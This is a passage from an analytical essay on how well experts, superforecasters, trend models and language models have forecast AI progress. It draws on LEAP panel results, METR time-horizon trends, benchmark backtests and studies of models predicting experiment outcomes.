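The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) should eventually provide the best evidence, because it asks the same experts and superforecasters about AI every month for at least three years. Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy, as measured by proper scoring rules. For quantities such as benchmark scores, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the first three surveys, the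 median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The people who agreed to join differed from those the institute invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. Twenty-eight per cent, compared with 14% of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid a lot of attention to AI risk. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely changed the results, though weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

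A later vote of the panel will resolve a few LEAP questions, such as whether its members will describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. These questions test how well people predict their colleagues' opinions, which may differ from how well they predict AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers objected to how it described the answers to one such question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

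By autumn 2026, AI systems had already reached or come close to several of the panel's forecasts for later dates.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | at least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

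The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI, had forecast 97% for 2030, well above most of the panel, but only 32% for the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the programming result. One reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. AI capabilities therefore improved less than the scores of individual models suggest. Even so, the forecast for 2026 was far too low, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

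Superforecasters did no better than experts at forecasting the length of software tasks AI could complete, with a median of 3.5 hours. The 3.1-hour result, from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, came out before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that by that spring superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts had. They started with lower estimates but seem to have responded more to the evidence.

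These early results make the panel look more pessimistic than it may turn out to be. When a question is about the best score by 2030, fast progress can show as early as 2026 that the median forecast was too low, but we can't know that it was too high until 2030. Questions on which progress is slower than expected, perhaps on self-driving cars or drug discovery, will mostly resolve later.

Questions that resolve on a fixed date avoid this bias, but they can have misleading starting points. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%. The institute had shown them a baseline of 2% for November 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, AI use grew by about 40%, while the panellists had expected it to double. The low baseline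 may explain why their forecast was too low even though they expected too much growth.

The median expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median forecast for a similar achievement was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports.

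Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off", which it was as a judgement about what AI could do. But because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, the question will probably resolve "no", which would give the 7% forecast a Brier score of about 0.005. The score for the experts' 20% for 2030 depends on whether the institute recognises a solution by then.

### Why a larger crowd wouldn't have helped

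Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds depends on judgements being independent and unbiased. Judgements about AI progress are often neither, because forecasters read the same papers, see the same charts and share assumptions about which tasks are hard.

Suppose everyone's forecast of a benchmark score has a shared error of b, plus an individual error that averages zero, has a standard deviation of s and is independent of other people's. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

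b² + s²/n.

Adding people shrinks only the second term. If everyone tends to forecast 30 points too low and individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, one person typically misses by 36 points, the average of ten people by 31 and the average of a thousand by 30. The median has the same weakness. It helped in the 2022 tournament because individual forecasts were noisy, but it couldn't correct the expectation of slow AI progress that most participants shared.

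Extremising makes a shared error worse. Suppose a crowd gives 10% to an event that then happens. The odds are 1 to 9, and extremising by squaring them gives 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2%. The Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale worsens from 0.81 to about 0.98. If the event hadn't happened, the score would have improved only from 0.01 to about 0.0001. Squaring the odds improves the average score only when such events happen less than about 5.6% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. The superforecasters' average for the four AI results was 9.7%, very close to the 10% in this example.

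If a thousand people doubt that AI will pass a test because it looks hard, they are all relying on the same evidence, like the two experts who saw the same coin flip, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident.

Correcting a shared error requires information from outside the crowd, such as the results of its earlier forecasts. An organiser who knew that a crowd usually expected too little could triple the odds, raising a 10% forecast to 25% and improving its score from 0.81 to 0.56. But a rule that raised every forecast would have worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology. It could also overshoot if the forecasters had already learned from their mistakes, as the people who answered after o3's announcement may have tried to do.

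### Reasons behind the misses

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen of the AI Digest's participants wrote. The explanations offer clues about what went wrong, but nobody has tested whether people who gave a particular reason were less accurate than others.

Many people forecasting Cybench scores said the benchmark was hard but didn't explain how that led to their forecast. The same belief had misled people about MATH. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A better guide is how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks that also looked hard. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

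Many participants also expected AI companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. This was reasonable to consider, since benchmark questions usually resolve on published scores, which depend on what companies choose to test and release, but participants seem to have given it too much weight. People correctly expected companies to work hard at improving their SWE-bench Verified scores, but the scores still came in lower than forecast. Epoch AI couldn't find a convincing explanation for this and thinks it may have been chance.

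The other main mistake on Cybench was ignoring the trend. But people who followed a trend could also be wrong. Many participants expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year. Part of their error came from the survey's baseline, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. A December baseline would have been about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion.

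Todd made a similar mistake with benchmarks. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of gains in percentage points, which he argues is wrong because going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. People who extended a straight line from low early scores would therefore have forecast too little progress even if nothing had sped up.

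## Trend models of AI capability as a forecasting aid

A trend model fits a curve to past AI performance and extends it into the future. People who forecast AI could use its predictions much as SAGE's forecasters used ARIMA's. But unlike a price series, which continues as long as people trade the product, a benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI and METR have each built a measure meant to outlast single benchmarks.

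### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. No benchmark covered every model, but enough models had taken several of the same tests to link them all. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The researchers chose the values that best matched all the scores at once and set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy older benchmark.

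Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is 2.5 and *a* is 4. If the best model's capability is 2.0, it scores 12%. If capability then rises by 0.55 a year, the best score will be 55% after one year and 92% after two. Steady progress on the capability scale can therefore look like a sudden jump on a single benchmark.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models has risen by 0.55 a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their method doesn't use release dates to estimate capabilities, so it didn't force the estimates to rise in a straight line over time.

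To test how well the trend forecasts, the researchers fitted it only to models released before September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier during that year was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers had deliberately chosen a cutoff just before such models appeared, which made the test hard, but it was a single test covering one year.

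The best fit with one change in trend puts the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A three-year forecast would add about 1.7 units using a single line for the whole period and 2.1 using the line since April 2024. It is hard to know which to use, because a similar search for speed-ups falsely detected one in 38% of simulations in which the trend had not changed.

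### The time horizon

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, not how long the model itself works.

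The researchers estimated each model's horizon, h, by assuming that its chance of completing a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This is typical of the models they tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

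The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Extending the trend, they predicted that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, a model would reach 167 hours at the end of 2028, or in August 2027 if each takes 131 days. METR published the 131-day figure in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), as its estimate of the pace since 2023.

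Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well from its score on their capability scale (R² = 0.85). Growth of 0.55 units a year on that scale corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. A forecaster who sees both measures rising shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

### What later models reached

In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, each fitted to a different period. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The table uses each doubling time to extend that horizon from the model's release in November 2025 to September 2026.

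| Period fitted | Doubling time | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 58 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, available by that September, could complete tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. It also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The long-run trend was therefore much too slow, while one of the other two was too slow and the other too fast, by roughly similar factors. The comparison is loose because METR had added longer tasks by then, and because its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is wider than the gap between the slowest and fastest projections.

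People who start from the trend still have to choose a growth rate. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026. The forecaster thought the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours months before the end of 2026.

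Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* used a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best measured figure the following April was 1.5 hours.

### Six methods, tested on past data

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Each started from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two methods predicted the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then converted that into a score with an S-shaped curve.

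The two general measures were PC-1, a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks, and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The researchers sorted 38 models by date into four groups, then tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

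| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their forecasts of January 2026. This was the second-best method, but they chose it because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use and most leading models have an Elo rating. The AI Digest's readers had forecast the same three benchmarks a few weeks earlier, so their forecasts can be compared directly with the trend model's.

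| Benchmark | Trend model, January 2026 | Readers' median, end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend model was slightly better on the first two benchmarks and much worse on the third. Its RE-Bench forecast relied on scores for just eight models. METR had made little effort to get the models to perform their best when it collected those scores, which the readers could allow for.

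On all three benchmarks, the model and the readers erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts couldn't have beaten the better of the two on any of them. This is consistent with a high correlation between their errors, but three benchmarks are too few to estimate one.

The 16-point error on Cybench was also well above the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points. Some of the backtest's test periods were only two months long, so it gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues warned about this limitation, and they also warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than they had predicted.

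### Two curves through the same points

Nearly all these forecasts assume that growth will continue at a constant percentage rate. An S-shaped curve looks almost the same until it begins to flatten. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours today and has been doubling every four months. The table compares an exponential with an S-shaped curve that can never exceed 1,000 hours. With t in years from now, they are

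exponential = 40 × 2^(3t)

S-shaped = 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 2^(−3t)).

| Time | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 38 minutes | 39 minutes |
| One year ago | 5.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Today | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In one year | 320 hours | 250 hours |
| In two years | 2,560 hours | 727 hours |

The two curves differ by about 4% in the past, far less than the uncertainty in any measured horizon, but by a factor of 3.5 two years from now. By then, one predicts that AI will complete tasks that take a person more than a year, and the other predicts tasks that take four or five months.

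In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and found that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. They also multiplied two S-shaped curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The result matched METR's exponential curve until about July 2026 and then levelled off. On this view, growth had looked exponential because reasoning arrived just as basic ability was levelling off, and growth would need another breakthrough to continue.

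The S-shaped curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison was unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They had fitted their curve to minimise this error, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the data. The S-shaped curve also had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

Later measurements went against both of Ge and colleagues' models. The first was an S-shaped curve with its turning point in June 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour and a half. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the implied ceiling was roughly three hours. By December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, though the paper's data stopped one model earlier. The second model levelled off below an exponential trend that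 itself turned out to be too slow.

That doesn't rule out a later slowdown, and Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR argues against fitting S-shaped curves before growth has visibly slowed, because tiny changes in the data can then produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but one may still exist, so a forecaster looking several years ahead should allow for growth with or without a ceiling.

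### Problems with the measurements

Long tasks are the weakest part of METR's data. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. By May, it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

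Revisions can also change the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January, its time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two trends covered mostly the same models. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

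Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems. For the seven systems measured with both METR's old and new tasks, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change of scale for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to estimate the adjustment precisely.

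Costa had planned to forecast capability from training compute, but only seven systems had both a published compute estimate and a METR horizon. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 73% came from METR. This partly reflects which records Costa chose to collect, but there are few alternatives to METR's series, and forecasters who all rely on it will share its errors.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that among longer tasks, difficulty could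 level off again or rise steeply.

An accurate trend on these tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

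### Would a trend chart help forecasters?

Simple models did better in the geopolitical trials, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale or on Epoch AI's capability scale is about the simplest trend model there is. The results so far suggest that choosing the period to fit matters at least as much as choosing the curve. SAGE's best model averaged two simple ones. A reasonable equivalent for AI progress would be to average trends fitted to different periods, though nobody seems to have tested this over many forecasts.

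SAGE's team also concluded that it should have checked its data more carefully instead of covering more questions. For AI trend models, that would mean timing people on more long tasks and re-testing the same models whenever the tasks change, before extending the trends to new subjects.

The trials give weaker evidence that better forecasters gain more from a model because they can tell when to ignore it. With AI, that means anticipating when a trend will break. In September 2024, someone who understood reasoning models could have correctly raised the trend's forecast. But expertise doesn't guarantee success. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computation on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Growth reported in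 November was still about ten times a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Outsiders may also lack the evidence they need. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so forecasters outside the company can't easily judge whether the faster pace will last.

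No published trial appears to compare people forecasting AI with and without a trend chart, but one LEAP question suggests that a chart could have changed some forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR's original long-run pace, a doubling every 207 days, would give 3.5 hours, close to the experts' median. METR's more recent estimate, a doubling every 131 days, would give 5.8 hours. A chart starting in 2019 might have left the experts' forecasts unchanged, while one starting in 2023 might have moved them towards faster progress.

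LEAP could test this by showing a random half of its panel a fitted trend with its uncertainty. The institute would need to include several different measures, because a single speed-up could make a steep trend look helpful on every question about software. It would also have to run the trial long enough for some trends to break, since a chart that helps while growth is steady could mislead forecasters when growth changes.

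## Language models as forecasters of AI research and AI progress

Language models can forecast parts of AI progress that trend charts don't cover, such as whether a new research idea will work. By 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert forecasters on general questions. But AI may be a harder subject for these systems, because a model's training data end months before most people use it and the field can change a lot in that time.

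### Predicting experiments before running them

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models on small machine-learning problems. They took eight tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, and started each with a program of middling quality. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented changes to these programs. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to sound reasonable but worsen it.

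This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results. Five models then received the task, the program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To compare across tasks, the researchers divided each score change by the standard deviation of all the actual score changes on that task. The last column below is calculated from the previous two.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
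|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster who always predicted no improvement would have been right about 57% of the time. All five models were more accurate than that, and they were even better at predicting whether the score would rise or fall when the researchers left out ideas that barely changed it.

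Two dice can illustrate R² and slope. Suppose a forecaster sees the first die and forecasts the total. The unseen die averages 3.5, so the best forecast is 9.5 after a 6 and 4.5 after a 1. The first die accounts for half of the variation in the total, so R² is 0.5. A total of 12 is 5 above the average of 7, but the forecast was only 2.5 above it, so the slope is 0.5. Although no one could forecast better from one die, this forecaster underestimates every very high total and overestimates every very low one.

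Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all five models underestimate large changes. That is true in the sense that it is true of the dice forecaster, but it doesn't mean that the models were timid. If f is the predicted change and x the actual one,

slope = cov(f, x) / var(x)

R² = cov(f, x)² / (var(f) × var(x)).

When a forecaster's predictions of every size are right on average, cov(f, x) equals var(f), so its slope and its R² both equal var(f)/var(x). All five models had slopes higher than their R², which means their predictions were too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change that was larger by one standard deviation, the actual change was larger by only about 0.8 standard deviations on average. By this measure the paper's models overestimated too, although the paper contrasts them with models in earlier research that overestimated effects in social science experiments.

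The researchers ran each idea only once, so chance in training affected some of the results. That would lower the R² and slope of even a perfect predictor, but it shouldn't change the last column much.

### How useful are these predictions?

A lab with many ideas and little computing power mainly needs to know which idea to try first. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest will on average achieve √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. Among twelve ideas, the best is typically about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. The idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would be about 1.1 better, and the lab would run one experiment instead of twelve.

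The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Half of the ideas in the test were meant to do harm, which made the good ones easier to identify, whereas a lab would be choosing among ideas that were all meant to help. The tasks were also old public competitions, so the models may have learned from published solutions what tends to work on them.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting abusive comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so a few large changes could account for some of the variation.

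Two examples show where the models' predictions succeeded and failed. In a task to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This presumably reveals the answer, since a known giver means that somebody gave. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would rise by 2.96 standard deviations, and it rose by 2.75. In a task on dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a setting that held the starting classifier much closer to a simple solution, and predicted that this would do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. The second case had no obvious clue, and the result depended on how training would go.

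More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the two weaker ones. Opus 5.5's R², for example, rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The researchers also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, a bias that would be a serious fault in a system that both proposes research and forecasts its results. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

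Other researchers have tried an easier task, predicting which of two ideas will do better. In *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025), Wen and colleagues did this for pairs of AI research methods tested on existing benchmarks. According to Bansal and colleagues, the best results on research ideas have come from models trained further on past outcomes. Another team found that giving a model records of earlier experiments improves its predictions. The ability to forecast research results therefore seems partly learnable. But a model trained on past results may learn which methods used to work, which is less helpful if the field changes direction.

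All these predictions concern single experiments. Someone could be good at them and still be poor at forecasting AI progress, which depends on how many experiments people run, how much computing power they have and whether the gains add up. Bansal and colleagues did not test sequences of ideas or the training of large language models.

### Predicting benchmark scores from a description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how well GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done on various tests. The forecasting model saw a description of the test and of how the researchers had run it, but not the test's name, its questions or any results. The dataset has 2,290 scores from 1,519 papers.

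GPT-5's predictions of the scores published in 2025 papers were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Predicting the average score every time would have been off by 23.0 points, even with the unfair advantage of using an average that nobody would know beforehand. GPT-5's error was almost the same on papers from 2023 and 2024, at 14.7 points, so it probably wasn't just remembering published scores.

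Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning made 20 predictions each from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average, and GPT-5 did better than the students on the same questions. This is one of the few direct comparisons of people and a model on questions about AI, but the sample is small, and doctoral students are not proven forecasters.

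The task was also to judge how hard a test was for an existing model, whereas a forecaster of AI progress has to judge how good future models will be. An error of 15 points is large for that purpose too, since the AI Digest's readers had smaller errors on several of the benchmarks they forecast for 2025.

### Will an advance happen?

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models directly about future advances. Their question set, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. The questions ask whether an advance will happen by a certain month, when it will happen, or which of four technical approaches will achieve it.

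The table gives the results for AI alone. The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer off by seven months scores 0.50.

| Model | Training data end | Yes or no | Which approach | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 46% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 60% | 77% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 46% | 52% | 0.40 |
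| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 55% | 37% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 38% | 33% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 54% | 46% | 0.42 |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% | |

These models are all older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, and some are much older. The figures for AI also include events from before each model's training data ended. For GPT-5.4, about 70% of the yes-or-no questions across all subjects are about such events.

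The way the yes-or-no questions were written explains a lot of the poor results on them. GPT-4o turned the summary of each published result into a question with the answer "yes". It then wrote an altered version with a higher number or an extra condition, and the researchers counted the answer to that version as "no". Its instructions suggested, for example, raising a score from 94.2% to 95.8%. A forecaster who expects a score between 90% and 98% has no good reason to answer those two questions differently, and anyone who gives the same answer to both gets 50% right.

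The "no" answers are also doubtful. A paper that reports a score of 94.2% doesn't show that nobody else had reached 95.8% by then.

Two of the researchers' results suggest that these questions measure something other than foresight. Across all subjects, GPT-5.4 scored 50% on events from before its training data ended and 49% on later ones. In a sample of 500 advances, it scored only 60% even when it could search the whole web for what had happened, so a forecaster without the answers can't be expected to do well.

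The six models averaged 64% on questions classed as being about AI benchmarks, which are closer to what people who forecast AI progress usually ask. But this was their best result among many subtopics, and it came from only about 59 questions, so the true figure is probably lower.

The models did much better at choosing the approach. GPT-5.4's 82% accuracy on AI questions can't come mainly from memory, because its accuracy across all subjects was only about four points lower on events after its training data ended. On one question, for example, DeepSeek R1 got the approach right but the date wrong. The question described results that a Chinese model, GLM-4.5, achieved in August 2025. DeepSeek R1 gave a 70% chance that such a model would appear by then, and correctly chose a design that uses only part of the network for each input. But when asked for a date, it answered July 2026.

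### Late dates and a biased sample

DeepSeek R1's late answer was typical. Across all subjects, every model's predicted dates for events after its training data ended were too late on average. GPT-5.4 was late by 9.5 months on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.6 and GPT-4o by 35.9. Wu and colleagues describe this as a systematic tendency to underestimate how fast science moves. They don't report separately whether the dates for AI were too early or too late on average.

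Some of this lateness arises because the researchers asked for dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose each of 100 advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 48 months. A forecaster who knows this predicts month 24 for each, which is right on average. After a year, about 25 have arrived, at month 6 on average. If a researcher scores only the forecasts for those 25, they will look 18 months late on average.

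The effect must be strong for GPT-5.4. Its training data ended in August 2025 and the last events in CUSP date from March 2026, so every advance it was asked about from after its training data ended had arrived within about seven months. A model that gave sensible dates for advances in general would still look late on this selection. The selection also makes it unfair to compare the models with a rule that always gives the average date of the later events. That rule scored 0.857 for GPT-5.4's period, but nobody could have known the average in advance.

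A fair test has to use questions written before anyone knows the answers. Wu and colleagues did this with a smaller set of questions in April 2026. For one question, the six models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems use a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, sooner than any of them had predicted.

The models also forecast scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. The best score without outside tools was 56.8% in April 2026. The six models' forecasts for October ranged from 59% to 68%, a rise of 2 to 11 points in six months. One of CUSP's earlier questions gives a score of 21.6% for June 2025, so the best score had risen by about 35 points in the ten months before April. All six forecasts therefore implied a sharp slowdown, because at the earlier pace the score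 would reach about 77% by October, whether projected along a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

It can be reasonable to forecast a slowdown on a test that is more than half solved, but the models may not have had the data to tell how fast scores had been rising. The published example of these questions gives the current best score but no earlier ones, and some of the models had training data from 2023. A person given only that one score would also have had to guess the pace. A current bot would search for earlier scores first, so these forecasts are weak evidence of how well it would do.

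### People and models on the same AI questions

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. Both received the same evidence from a web search limited to earlier material.

| Question | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 73% | 52.5% |
| Which approach? | 67% | 40% |
| When? (date score) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The people did better on all three. The date scores are equivalent to always being off by about four and six months. But the people answered after many of the advances had happened. Although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised, they may still have vaguely remembered that models had become good at something. This could explain a good part of the gap on the yes-or-no questions, where GPT-5.4 did poorly even with a full web search.

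GPT-4o also doesn't represent current models well. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach on 82% of CUSP's AI questions without any search, while the people scored 67% on a different set of questions. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-5 beat people who worked from the same descriptions. Together, the results suggest that people knew more about AI than the models of 2024 did, but don't show that they still do.

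Live tournaments would be better evidence. Metaculus includes AI among the 17 categories of questions in FutureEval, but its spring 2026 analysis doesn't give separate scores for each category. Either bots or professionals could therefore be ahead on AI questions despite their near tie overall.

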